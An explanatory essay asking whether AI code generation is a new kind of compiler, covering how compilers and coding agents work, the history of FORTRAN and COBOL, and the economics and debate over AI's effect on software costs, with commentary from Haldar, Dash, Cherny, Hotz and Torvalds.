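# AI code generation as a new kind of compiler, and the economics of software work

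## Compilers, AI coding tools and the stages of making software

AI code generation is the use of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to turn requests in ordinary language into working computer programs. The first widely used tools appeared in 2022, and by 2026 most professional programmers used later ones every week. Some programmers see these tools as the next step after the compiler, which spared them from writing machine instructions themselves, and expect software to become much cheaper. Others reply that typing code was always a small part of the cost, and that most of the money goes to deciding what to build, structuring it and checking it. Much of the disagreement is about what a compiler does, which is easiest to see in a very small program.

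### Source code, machine code and compilers

A processor, the chip that runs programs, can carry out only machine code, which consists of strings of bits that each stand for a small operation, such as copying a number or adding two numbers. Hardly anyone writes machine code by hand. People write and edit source code, the text that defines a program, in a language such as C or Rust, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions a machine can run.

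*Diving into Assembly*, part of the computing textbook *Dive into Systems*, walks through a C function that adds two to a number. The compiler turns the sum `a + 2` into two instructions. The first copies the value of `a` from memory into a register, a storage slot inside the processor, and the second adds two to the value in the register. If `a` is 40, the register holds 40 after the first instruction and 42 after the second. Each instruction takes up three bytes, which programmers write as 8b 45 fc and 83 c0 02. The final 02 is the number two, and fc represents minus four, which locates `a` in memory relative to a fixed reference point.

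The function compiles to seven instructions, and the other five are housekeeping. One of them stores `a` in memory immediately before the next one loads it back, which a programmer writing by hand would not do. The compiler does it because it is following fixed rules with optimisation turned off. Light optimisation removes most of this waste. In Wellesley College's lecture slides *x86 basics*, for example, the line `t = x + y` becomes a single add instruction.

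So the instructions can differ from one compiler version or set of options to the next. The meaning of the source code doesn't change, because the definition of the C language fixes what the sum must produce and a correct compiler has to follow it. Programmers rely heavily on this. When a program has a bug, they change the source code and compile again, and most of them never look at the bytes.

### What a language model does when it writes code

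A language model continues text. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". If a larger model receives a description of a Python function for downloading a file and the opening words of its definition, it writes the rest of the function. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words that each correspond to a number. It produces one token at a time, each time taking all the text so far as its input. A user's plain-language request to the model is called the prompt.

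At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks among the likely ones partly by chance. The same prompt can therefore produce different programs on different occasions, so engineers call the system non-deterministic. The model learned to link phrases in a prompt to lines of code by training on enormous quantities of existing text and code, rather than from fixed rules like those in the definition of C, which specify the result of `a + 2`.

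A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model wrapped in software that can act. Willison defines the term in *What is agentic engineering?*: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function the software offers the model, such as running a command on the computer. The software sends the model the user's prompt along with a hidden list of tools and instructions for calling them. When the model's output contains a call in the right format, the software runs the command and adds the result to the text. It then sends the whole exchange back so the model can continue, because the model retains nothing between requests. If the agent's code fails a test, the software adds the error message to the text, and the model often corrects the code in its next output. According to Willison, a crude version of this loop takes only a few dozen lines of code, but a good one takes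 much more work.

An agent writes ordinary source code, which a compiler (or some equivalent) still has to process before it can run. The language model turns a prompt into source code, and the compiler turns source code into machine code. When people call AI a compiler, they are comparing those two steps.

### Three generations of tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of developers, sorts AI coding tools by how much supervision they need.

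Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, launched the first popular example, GitHub Copilot, in June 2022. The developer accepts or ignores each suggestion and in practice remains the author of the program. Chatbots came soon afterwards, and for a while many developers copied code back and forth between a chat window and their own files.

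Interactive agents, which Demirer and colleagues call "sync agents", arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the code and tries again if something breaks. The developer watches, approves changes and is responsible for what goes into the project. Cursor's agent works inside a code editor, while Claude Code began as a command-line tool.

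An autonomous agent takes a task and returns finished changes without supervision along the way. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. A developer gives it an issue, the same written description of a task that a human colleague would get, and the agent starts up on a remote machine, finds the relevant code, edits it and runs the tests. It then submits a pull request, a set of changes for others to check before it joins the main program. The developer can accept the changes or ask for revisions. Demirer and colleagues call these tools "async agents" and note that the line between them and interactive agents is blurring, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work either way.

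In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, each generation also covers more stages of the work. Autocomplete speeds up the writing of lines. Interactive agents produce whole files and make it easier for the developer to package and explain the changes. Autonomous agents continue as far as the pull request. In this scheme, none of the three helps publish the finished version.

By late 2026 this was everyday practice. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September that agents had first drafted, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that developers who use AI do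 so mainly to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to find bugs (61%), while only 20% use it to deploy or run live systems. Willison, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), dates reliable results on daily coding problems to November 2025, and adds that a year later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could build any software that a person could imagine and clearly describe. Much of the dispute is about how much work it takes to describe software clearly.

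### One small feature, from request to maintenance

Suppose a manager at an online shop asks for a "forgot my password" page. The stages below overlap in practice, and the team often returns to an earlier one when it finds a problem.

The first stage is requirements, when somebody turns the manager's wish into a specification, a statement of what the program must do. Most specifications are informal, written in prose, while formal ones use logic that a machine can check. The manager's wish is underspecified, meaning that many different programs would satisfy it, including plenty that would let strangers into customers' accounts. The *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, a guide from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, warns that the feature looks easy but is a common source of security holes. If the page answers "no such account" to an unknown address, an attacker can type in addresses and learn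 who the customers are. OWASP therefore recommends the same message, after the same delay, whether or not the account exists. The link in the email should be hard to guess, work once and expire "after an appropriate period", so somebody at the shop must decide whether that means ten minutes or a day. Somebody must also decide whether a reset logs the customer out on every other device automatically or only offers to.

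Architecture is the division of a program into parts and the rules by which the parts work together. The rule about delay affects it, because a page that sends the email before it answers will reply more slowly to known addresses than to unknown ones. A designer may therefore have the page answer at once and leave the email to a separate part that works in the background. The designer also has to decide where to store the reset codes and which part enforces the rules for a valid password, since the rest of the shop needs the same rules and two copies will end up different. OWASP advises against logging the customer in automatically after a reset, because doing so complicates the code that keeps track of who has logged in, which tends to introduce security flaws.

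The next stage is coding, in which a person or an agent writes the source code. Developers usually work on a separate copy of the project, called a branch, and save their progress as commits. A commit is a recorded, reversible change to the code with a short description, such as "add table for reset codes".

Testing means running the program to check whether it meets the specification. For this page, a tester would request resets for a known and an unknown address and compare the wording and timing of the responses. The tester would also click the same link twice, try a link after it expires, and send a thousand requests for one customer to see whether the shop floods that person's inbox.

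The developer now opens a pull request, and a colleague does the code review, checking the proposed changes before the project accepts them. Review can catch problems that testing misses. For example, the program needs the shop's web address to write the link in the email, and one quick way to get it is to copy it from the incoming request. The code will pass every ordinary test, but an attacker can forge that part of the request. The shop will then email its customer a genuine reset code inside a link to the attacker's site. OWASP warns about this mistake, but the reviewer has to know enough to look for it.

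Once the reviewer approves, the developer merges the changes into the main program, and customers get them with the next release. A release is a published version of a program, normally with a version number and a list of what is new. The code then needs maintenance for as long as the shop stays open. For example, the email provider may change its rules, customers may ask for codes by text message, or the shop may add a second login step that the reset page has to fit. Whoever updates the code must first understand what somebody else wrote, perhaps years earlier.

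### Productivity, complements and price elasticity

Productivity is output per hour of work, and in software it depends on what counts as output. A developer with an agent may produce far more lines of code per hour, somewhat more pull requests and hardly any more releases. Economists use the term pass-through for the share of a gain at one stage of production that appears at a later stage. If a team doubled its commits and published 20% more releases, the pass-through would be one fifth.

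How much of a gain at one stage reaches the final output depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can replace each other, as oil and gas can in heating a house, while complements are of little use without each other. Code and code review look like complements. If a team's only reviewer can check ten pull requests a day, the team will accept ten a day whether its agents submit fifteen or fifty. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that the inputs are complements. Demirer and colleagues draw two conclusions about a chain of stages, holding people's work at the later stages fixed. With complements, even unlimited free code raises final output only up to a ceiling. And if two tools raise output equally at their own stages, the one used nearer the end of the chain raises final output more, because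 fewer bottlenecks come after it.

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity customers buy rises when the price falls by one percent. If software gets 10% cheaper and customers buy 20% more of it, the elasticity is about 2 and total spending on software rises. If they buy only 5% more, the elasticity is about a half and spending falls. Similarly, when each program takes half the work, programmers' total hours grow only if people want more than twice as many programs.

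### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments about whether AI is "a new compiler" tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Programmers who compile their code keep the source and ignore the compiled output. It is unclear whether they could likewise keep a prompt and ignore the source code an AI generates from it, since prompts are usually underspecified and models are non-deterministic. Some people who accept the comparison between AI and compilers expect one person to be able to build far more, while others conclude that AI is just another tool.

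Another question is how much of the cost of software, such as the reset page, comes from coding, and whether AI can also take over the requirements, the architecture and the checking. Willison (2026) says on *Lenny's Podcast* that only typing out the code is fading away. He says engineers are still responsible for things like working out what is possible and what is worth building, choosing which trade-offs to accept, and making sure the result is fast and secure. He also credits these skills for how fast experts can work with agents, which suggests that the tools and the expertise are complements, at least for now.

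How AI code generation will affect prices and jobs is a third question, separate from whether it is a kind of compiler. Someone who thinks prompts can't serve as source code may still expect software to get much cheaper, because an agent can also cut costs by quickly writing ordinary source code that people then keep and maintain as usual. Whether programmers would lose work depends on how many more programs people want at the lower price and how much human work each one still takes.

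## What the first compilers did to the cost of programming

The comparison between AI and compilers is based on the 1950s, when programs first took over the writing of machine instructions and coding became several times cheaper. The people who built those programs left detailed accounts of the savings they hoped for, the savings they achieved, and why so many colleagues doubted them.

### Hopper and the library of subroutines

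Programmers around 1950 wrote machine code by hand, often in octal, a base-eight shorthand for bits. Grace Hopper, a mathematician who had learned to program in the US Navy, described the strain this caused in her *Keynote Address* (1978) to a conference on the history of programming languages. The Navy's Mark I, which she programmed in 1944, did three additions a second. UNIVAC I, which she worked on a few years later, did 3,000 and was "chewing up programs awful fast", but programmers had not sped up to match.

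Programmers saved some effort by copying subroutines, ready-made code for common jobs such as computing a sine, from each other's notebooks. Every subroutine assumed that it started at line 0, so whoever copied it into the middle of a program had to add the new starting position to each address inside it. Hopper found that programmers were bad at both adding and copying, and would write a 4 as an A or a B as 13.

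Between October 1951 and May 1952, Hopper wrote a program called A-0 that did the copying and adding instead. The mathematician still had to break a formula into steps and, for each step, write a short code for the subroutine, followed by its inputs and outputs. *The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952) gives the example of *y* = *e*^(−*x*²) sin *cx*, where the steps are to square *x*, take the exponential of minus the result, multiply *x* by *c*, take the sine, and multiply the two answers together. The computer then fetched the subroutines from a library, corrected their addresses and set them end to end. Hopper called the program a compiler because pulling things out of a library is compiling them.

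Hopper, who invented A-0, predicted that programming with a well-stocked library would take "hours, rather than weeks". A-0 made no real attempt to produce fast code. The motive for building it is easier to document than its effect on programming time. Hopper observed in 1952 that once a company had paid for its computer, vice-presidents began to notice the cost of programming.

Hopper took 200 copies of the paper to the conference in Pittsburgh and carried about 100 home. Colleagues told her that computers could only do arithmetic and lacked the imagination a programmer needed. Still, by the end of 1953 the Army Map Service and several other organisations had used A-2, the successor to A-0, and some wrote to confirm that it saved them time.

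### What IBM expected to save

The larger test came from IBM, where John Backus proposed a compiler for the company's next scientific computer, the 704, in late 1953. Backus (1981) explains in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that a computer centre usually spent at least as much on its programmers as on the machine, and that debugging took between a quarter and a half of the machine's time. If a centre spent $100 on programmers and $100 on the computer, $25 to $50 of the computer money went to debugging. Programming and debugging together could therefore take up to three quarters of the budget, and that share would rise as computers got cheaper.

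*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) reported similar proportions. In most scientific and engineering work on large machines, preparing the problem accounted for about two thirds of the cost, and planning, writing and debugging took more than 90% of the elapsed time. The paper also reported that working out a general plan was often a small job compared with turning it into machine instructions. The compiler therefore took over what was then the expensive part of this kind of work, which matters for the comparison with AI. The team expected it to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what they had been.

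FORTRAN, short for "formula translating", let a scientist write something close to ordinary algebra. One root of a quadratic equation took a single statement:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

The `**` means "to the power of", and `SQRTF` is the square root. The compiler worked out the order of operations, computed `B/2.0` once although it appears twice, and squared it by plain multiplication because that was quicker than the general routine for powers. Other statements handled repetition, so a programmer could apply the same calculation to a thousand numbers without writing out how the machine should step through them. The programmer still had to spell out the procedure but, with FORTRAN, no longer needed to know how the 704 would carry it out.

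### The objection that compiled code would be slow

Programmers in 1954 had good reasons to doubt that a machine could do this well. According to Backus, earlier systems had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Their promoters had also credited them with almost human abilities to understand what a user needed, but they turned out to be awkward at clerical tasks and full of exceptions. When Backus and two colleagues visited future customers of the 704 in late 1954 and early 1955, most of their listeners were sceptical, above all of the claim that the output would be efficient. Much of this distrust was of salesmen, because customers were used to finding serious restrictions in finished systems that nobody had mentioned beforehand.

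The new computer, the 704, made the problem harder. Older machines had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers. They spent most of their time in slow subroutines that imitated it, so a clumsy translation added relatively little to the running time. The 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, which made inefficient code more noticeable. Backus believed FORTRAN might not win acceptance if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. His team therefore treated the language as the easy part and put most of its effort into producing efficient machine code.

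One problem was allocating the index registers, which a processor uses to keep its place in a list of numbers. The 704 had three, and a program might need dozens. The compiler first wrote the program as if there were unlimited registers. It then simulated the program running, using random numbers to choose which way each branch went, and estimated which stretches would run most often. It gave those stretches priority for the real registers, so that most of the loading and unloading took place in code that seldom ran. Backus recalled that the results astonished even the team, who saw rearrangements they would not have thought of themselves.

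Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that users found FORTRAN programs ran at about the same speed as hand-coded ones, which answered the main objection to compilers. Sceptics could check the compiled code, because the design allowed the compiler to print it as readable machine instructions.

### How much FORTRAN saved

The best-known example is a job that Backus and colleagues described in 1957. After a one-day course and some time with the manual, a programmer wrote the program in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first answers were wrong, so the programmer traced the error to one FORTRAN statement, rewrote it, compiled again and got the right results. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging.

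Backus and colleagues warned that a case history chosen by a system's inventors is seldom a good measure of its usefulness. This one was flattering, at 21 instructions per statement. The ratio ranged from about 4 to 20 across their first set of problems, and in 1958 Backus put the average at 7.

Better evidence came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of programming and machine time. Backus reported that a debugged instruction cost the company about a quarter as much when programmed in FORTRAN as in symbolic machine language. At an average of 7 instructions per FORTRAN statement, this suggests that a statement cost nearly twice as much to write and debug as one hand-written instruction. The comparison was between different jobs, though, and FORTRAN may have gone to the jobs that suited it. Most other installations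 could not supply accurate costs.

Cutting the cost of coding to a quarter lowers the total cost of solving a problem by a smaller proportion. Backus put programming and debugging at between half and three quarters of the total cost under the older method. If that part fell by three quarters and everything else stayed the same, the total would fall by between 38% and 56%, because the cost of running the program on the computer would remain.

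### Bugs, corrections and quick adoption

In 1954 the team wrote that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called this hopelessly optimistic, and because of that optimism the first version was poor at spotting mistakes in what the programmer typed. The compiler itself was late and full of faults. For more than two years the team expected to finish it in about six months, and they spent the winter of 1956–57 debugging it at night, when the computer was free.

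IBM sent the Fortran compiler to customers in April 1957. One copy, an unlabelled deck of some 2,000 punched cards, apparently reached a Westinghouse laboratory without instructions, and the staff got it working by guesswork. The compiler rejected their test program because of a missing comma. Once they had fixed that, the program printed 28 pages of correct results with a few layout errors. Other customers had more trouble. Their telegrams, letters and phone calls about faults kept the IBM team busy until late that summer, and the team posted correction cards to every installation.

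Programmers corrected errors in their own FORTRAN programs, and IBM fixed faults in the compiler once for everybody. Early on, the two kinds of error were hard to tell apart, and Backus and colleagues admitted that debugging the compiler at the same time had clouded their experience of debugging programs.

Despite this, FORTRAN soon came into wide use. A survey of 26 installations in April 1958, a year after its release, indicated that more than half of them used it for most of their problems. Later that year Backus reported that FORTRAN, which customers had scarcely believed in three years earlier, was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so IBM 704s then in use. He drew this figure from users' reports, and it measures the share of instructions, not of programmers or programs.

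### COBOL and the manager who could read programs

Hopper noticed that most people who handled payrolls and inventories were uncomfortable with mathematical symbols, so in December 1953 she proposed that they write business programs in English statements instead. History of Information's *Grace Hopper Writes "Flow-Matic" for the UNIVAC II* quotes her challenging anyone who preferred symbols to try teaching them to vice-presidents, a colonel or an admiral, as she said she had.

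Grace Hopper's management told her that computers couldn't understand English. So her team built a small working model and ran a program with lines such as `COMPARE PRODUCT #A WITH PRODUCT #B`. To show that the approach was general, they swapped the English words for French ones, then for German. But management thought it obvious that an American computer built in Philadelphia could not understand French or German, and the team spent four months assuring them that nobody would program it in anything but English.

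Hopper argued that the computer understood none of the three languages. It compared patterns of bits, and any word would work if the compiler had a fixed rule for it. She therefore called the result a code, not a language. The statements looked like English, but the compiler could process only those written in its fixed forms.

The product went on sale as FLOW-MATIC. Remington Rand Univac's sales brochure, *Introducing a New Language for Automatic Programming Univac Flow-Matic*, listed seven savings for the customer. FLOW-MATIC then became one of the main models for COBOL, the "common business oriented language" that grew out of a 1959 meeting at the Pentagon. In *Developing COBOL*, gilpress cites a survey from that year that put the average cost of programming a data-processing installation at $800,000, with a further cost for translating the programs whenever the hardware changed.

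COBOL's designers hoped to reduce both costs, and they also expected managers to be able to read the programs. A training text from the IBM System/360 era, *COBOL Program Fundamentals* (1967), repeats the claim that good COBOL is "easy to read and comprehend, for non-programmers as well as for programmers". How many managers ever read the programs is unclear. Someone who can follow each line of an inventory program still has to work out whether the lines together give the right price for every item, including items missing from a file.

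The promise that one program would run on every machine was easier to check. Turley, in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science*, notes that two different computers compiled and ran the same COBOL program in 1960. But manufacturers wrote their own compilers and interpreted the specification differently. The Navy, which owned nearly every kind of computer, wanted the same answers from all of them and brought Hopper back in the late 1960s to help. This led to a set of test programs that checked each COBOL compiler against the standard. Hopper thought they were the first software built to check other software, and similar tests for FORTRAN followed. Meanwhile, the specification kept changing. The National Bureau of Standards' *CODASYL COBOL Journal of Development 1968* (1969) lists new versions from 1960 onwards.

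Programmers who now trust compilers without looking at the output rely on years of bug reports, written standards and shared tests, as well as the original idea. Hopper regretted that language designers had neglected such tests at the start.

### "Automatic programming" and the estimates that followed

In the 1950s people called all of these systems "automatic programming", a phrase that covered almost anything that spared the programmer a chore. For some it meant writing a short word in place of a numeric code, and for others it meant a library of subroutines or a complete language like FORTRAN.

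The phrase "automatic programming" was still in use in 1985, when the software engineer David Parnas argued that the United States could not build trustworthy software for its planned missile defence system. Some people hoped that engineers could write a specification and have the computer produce the program. Parnas replied that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. The earliest paper he knew on the subject, from the 1940s, proposed that a programmer should type a code such as `CLA` and let the computer punch the right holes in a paper tape. By 1985 that was a very basic tool. FORTRAN, too, had been called automatic programming before it came to be seen as ordinary programming.

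Parnas argued that if a specification sets out the steps of a calculation, writing it is writing a program, and little has changed. If it states only the desired result, the computer has to find the steps, and in his experience the resulting programs were usually hopelessly inefficient. People also made mistakes in such specifications, just as they did in programs.

Parnas accepted that the first compilers had brought very large gains, but he doubted that better languages could do it again. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in 1986 that most observers credited high-level languages, whose statements each stand for several machine instructions, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Brooks thought this gain came from removing difficulties that belonged to the machine rather than to the problem. He had suggested a similar figure in 1975,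 based on a large operating-system project at MIT where programmers seemed to finish about as many statements a year in a high-level language as in machine-level code. If that is right, programmers are about five times as productive when each statement they write replaces five machine instructions.

These figures are close to the fourfold saving in IBM's records, which is reassuring, but Brooks was reporting a general opinion, not a controlled comparison. Nobody seems to have had two matched teams write the same large system, one in each kind of language.

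### More programs and more programmers

The fall in coding costs is the best-documented part of the compiler precedent. The evidence comes mainly from IBM, which had a commercial interest because it sold the computers. But customers moved most of their work to the compiler within eighteen months, and they had little reason to do so if it saved them nothing.

Early users also testified that compilers led to programs nobody would otherwise have written. The first FORTRAN programs were about 100 to 7,500 machine instructions long. By 1958 researchers were using the language to build a program that proved theorems in geometry, which they expected to reach about 16,000 instructions. According to Backus, some of them felt this would have been virtually impossible if they had also had to manage the details of the machine. FORTRAN also brought in people who had never programmed, and Backus and colleagues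 described successful courses for them lasting one to three days. The team had meant from the start for scientists and engineers to write their own programs.

It is harder to say how much of the later growth in the profession was due to compilers. In 1951 the people working on programming methods in the United States were few enough to get to know one another at a Navy seminar. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 1.9 million jobs for software developers and testers in 2023. Over those seven decades computers also became vastly cheaper and faster, and businesses found uses for them that had nothing to do with how programmers wrote code. According to Hopper, part of the causation ran the other way, since faster machines created a demand for programs that hand coding couldn't meet, and she wrote her compiler to help meet it. The growth shows that a large saving in labour per program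 is compatible with far more programmers, but not that the saving produced them or that the next such saving will produce more.

Compilers also moved some of the expense elsewhere. The first FORTRAN compiler took 18 person-years to write, and compilers then had to be maintained. Users had to wait for their programs to compile, which Backus thought was the most obvious defect of FORTRAN's second version. Organisations with large collections of programs had to keep them working as the languages changed. In 1978, Hopper was complaining about the work of moving the Navy's programs from the 1968 version of COBOL to the 1974 one, and she wanted the language committees to supply a program that would do the conversion automatically. Contemporaries described these costs clearly but rarely put a price on them, so nobody can subtract them from the savings with any confidence.

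## The case that AI code generation is a new compiler

Most people who call language models compilers have the history of earlier compilers in mind. Programmers stopped writing machine instructions once compilers could do it for them, and in time most of them stopped reading the instructions too. If source code goes the same way, people will write something close to ordinary English, and few of them will look at the Python or C generated from it.

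### English as a programming language

On 24 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted that "The hottest new programming language is English". In *LLMs are compilers*, the programmer Vivek Haldar built an argument about large language models (LLMs) around that line. He thought that code in languages such as C++ and Java was becoming the output of an even higher-level language, the prompt. He also thought that writing such code by hand would lose its value, as writing assembly did. Most programmers stopped writing assembly, a text shorthand for machine instructions, once compilers could produce it well enough.

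Haldar's evidence came from small exercises. On a set of problems from introductory programming courses, Copilot solved half from the problem description alone and 60% of the rest after somebody reworded the description, for a total of 80% without anyone editing the code. Developers who got wrong code from such tools tended not to debug it, and either adjusted the prompt until it worked or wrote the program themselves. The computer scientist Crista Lopes explained to ChatGPT in English, with examples, how to perform the first step of a compiler, splitting a program's text into names, numbers and symbols, and it did so. Parsel, a research system, turned four lines of indented plain language into 114 lines of Python. That is about 28 lines of output per line of input, compared with 21 instructions per statement in the best-known FORTRAN example. In both cases the system's inventors picked the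 example.

Haldar admitted that Copilot still produced incorrect code. He expected models to become as reliable as compilers "sooner or later", and thought they would then truly be compilers from English to working code. He was more cautious in a later post, *Metaphors for thinking about LLMs*, which describes the compiler, the search engine and the colleague in the next chair as useful but imperfect comparisons.

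Marcondes, Almeida and Novais (2023), of the University of Minho in Portugal, presented a similar idea at a symposium on programming languages. In *Large Language Models*, which they called speculative, they asked whether natural language could be the fourth generation of programming, after punched cards, assembly and high-level languages. They argued that ChatGPT itself was not a compiler, because it returns source code that still needs translating. A proper fourth-generation compiler would produce a program ready to run, and its users should no more edit the underlying code than a C programmer should edit assembly. If the program didn't work as intended, they would correct the prompt. The paper ends by comparing current fears about the technology with those about the first high-level languages.

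Marcondes and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a beginner's exercise, in which five soldiers fetch cookies for the Queen of Hearts and a program must find who brought the most. The model wrote well-structured Python, and restating the problem in set notation did not clearly improve the code. For larger software, they saw no reason for a new kind of compiler to shorten the months that a big project spends collecting thousands of changing requirements. A prompt for one step in a conference-registration system might describe an author entering an email address and the system sending a confirmation link, but leave out which server the service runs on and what the email says. They therefore pictured the source of a large program as a structured document of many prompts, with the compiler asking the programmer about the gaps. Writing such a document would be much like the requirements stage of the password-reset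 page.

### Distrusted, then inspected, then ignored

Anil Dash makes the fullest case in *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026). Dash started programming in BASIC when other people still wrote assembly. Older programmers he knew at first checked whether they liked the assembly their compilers produced, but they gradually learned to trust the compilers and stopped looking. A few experts went on tuning assembly by hand, for instance to get the most out of a games console, but very few newcomers learned it. Dash thinks the pattern may be repeating, with AI tools now hiding the source code too.

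The argument begins with the claim that programmers distrust each new layer of translation, then use it while checking its output, and finally ignore the output. Generated source code has reached the checking stage. If the pattern holds, people will stop reading it and will keep and edit the specifications it came from instead. *Agentic Coding* (Rizvi-Martel, 2026) also compares resistance to agents with the mistrust of earlier layers. Rizvi-Martel expects developers to "code" requirements in natural language, though he is unsure what their tools will look like.

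This history is good evidence that distrust alone doesn't count against the new tools. It is weaker evidence that they will succeed, because it covers only the layers that did. People were never able to ignore the output of the systems that had made Backus's customers sceptical by 1954. They could ignore FORTRAN's output because they found that its programs ran fast enough.

Dash's conclusion also depends on demanding conditions. A team that wants to direct code without reading it has to specify how the code should work and keep the model supplied with the project background each task requires. It has to pay for enough computing to generate redundant versions of the code, so that some can fail. It also has to enforce tests, including tests by people, with "a named, accountable party" behind them. Dash argues that teams that do all this can treat code as programmers now treat compiled output.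 They will edit plain-language documents, which they will often draft with a model.

These conditions differ from what compiler users have to do. A compiler's maker can fix its mistakes once for everybody, as IBM did with FORTRAN. In Dash's scheme, each team has to check every program to see whether the model's code meets the specification. Better models would make failures rarer, but the team would still need the tests and the accountable person. Any estimate of the savings has to subtract this running cost, which compiler users don't have.

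Dash also wants the freedom to change suppliers, a goal that buyers of COBOL would have recognised. He distrusts the large AI companies and urges programmers to give part of the work to cheap open models on their own machines. In February 2026 he thought those models could handle many subtasks but not yet a whole application of significant size.

### Three claims that come apart

The claim that AI is a new compiler may mean that the prompt is now the source code, the text that people keep and correct. It may also mean that nobody needs to read the generated code, or that the cost of software will fall as the cost of coding fell after FORTRAN. Each of these can be true without the others, though it is natural to expect all three together because they were all roughly true of FORTRAN.

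A team can save money with AI code generation without treating the prompt as source code, because it can keep and maintain the generated Python. It can also save money while still reading the code. Alex Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, expects the price of most software to collapse, but says that people cannot delegate their understanding of a program to AI and that owning a program depends on that understanding. Ewerlöf says nobody has to read the code in three cases: proofs of concept, software for one's own use, and cyberattacks, where the attacker leaves the risk to somebody else.

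Programmers can also read less code without treating prompts as the source. Willison quotes the designer Matt Webb, who said in March 2026 that he was looking at lines of code less than ever and thinking about architecture more than ever. Webb was putting that thought into libraries, reusable pieces of code that solve a hard problem behind a simple interface. Somebody has to design these libraries carefully, and because they are sound, the programs that use them can be written casually.

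Marcondes and colleagues accept that the prompt is the source code and that nobody should edit the code generated from it. But they expect the work of collecting requirements to continue as before, so on their view the new compiler might save much less work than the old one did. A cautious team could also make the specification its master copy and still inspect every line generated from it, much as early FORTRAN users could print the machine instructions.

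### "Coding is largely solved"

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads it at Anthropic, explained on a February 2026 podcast why he believes coding is "solved" (Lenny's Newsletter, *Head of Claude Code*). Ben Wilson's *Coding Is Solved. Now What?* (2026) quotes him as saying "Coding is largely solved". It reports that Cherny had not edited a line of code by hand since November 2025 and submitted 10 to 30 pull requests a day, all written by Claude Code. It also reports that Anthropic's engineering team had grown about fourfold while productivity per engineer tripled.

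Cherny narrowed the claim a few months later. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he complained that people take the phrase out of context and said he meant coding was solved "for the kinds of coding that I do". He works on small, fairly new programs. Some of Anthropic's customers, such as NASA, have very large and complicated ones, where the model still makes mistakes. Cherny also described asking a couple of hundred people at the start-up programme Y Combinator how much of their code Claude Code wrote. Half raised their hands for all of it, and one person for none. Most of their companies had only a few people and presumably young programs, so the result fits his narrower claim but can't support a wider one.

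Cherny agreed with critics that coding is a small part of engineers' work, although he put it at perhaps half of his own day before the agents came. Removing that half, with the rest of the day unchanged, would double what an engineer gets done, but Anthropic reports a tripling. Either Claude also shortened the other half, for example by helping with debugging, or the measure of productivity rose faster than useful output did. Cherny works for the company that sells the tool, and outsiders can't tell from these accounts how Anthropic measured productivity.

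According to Wilson's summary, Cherny advises people who want to keep up to have the AI plan first, let it do the first pass, and still review the output.

### If AI is a compiler, it is a tool

George Hotz, a well-known hacker who runs the machine-learning library tinygrad and blogs as geohot, accepted the comparison in September 2025 but used it to argue against the excitement about AI. He argued that AI can code only in the sense that a compiler can, and that in its current form it is arguably worse than a compiler.

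Hotz agreed with Haldar that the prompt is the source code and the model outputs a compiled version of it. When the result is wrong, he said, changing the original prompt and recompiling often works better than sending corrections. He concluded that the user is still programming, but in English, which he considers a poor programming language because it is imprecise and hard to predict. If people prefer it anyway, he argued, existing languages and libraries must be bad, and the billions going into AI coding companies would do more good if spent on better ones. He also denied that AI coding saves anyone time, citing a study in which developers felt 20% faster with AI but were actually 19% slower.

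Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, described how his own programming tools had changed in a May 2026 talk to open-source developers, reported in TechRadar's *'AI is a great tool, but it's a tool'*. He grew up writing machine code as bare numbers, then discovered assemblers, which turn assembly into those numbers, then compilers, and was now "figuring out AI tools are good too". He gets angry when people say that AI wrote 99% of their code, partly because, counted the same way, compilers have written practically all machine code for decades.

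Torvalds said in the same talk that AI would increase productivity tenfold, and Hotz reports that he credited compilers with a thousandfold increase. The thousandfold figure is far above the four- or fivefold gains that people reported for the first high-level languages. It still has some merit, because nobody would attempt to write a modern program in machine code, so most software has no hand-coding cost to compare with.

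Torvalds disagrees with Dash about reading the code that AI generates. He looks at what it writes for his hobby projects, and even at the assembly that code compiles to. He said programmers have to understand "not just your prompts" but also the end result, because otherwise they cannot maintain it in the long term. Most C programmers don't read the assembly their compiler produces, so Torvalds is asking them to check AI output more closely than compiler output. He would have little reason to insist on this if AI translated as reliably as a C compiler.

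### Hotz and Torvalds during 2026

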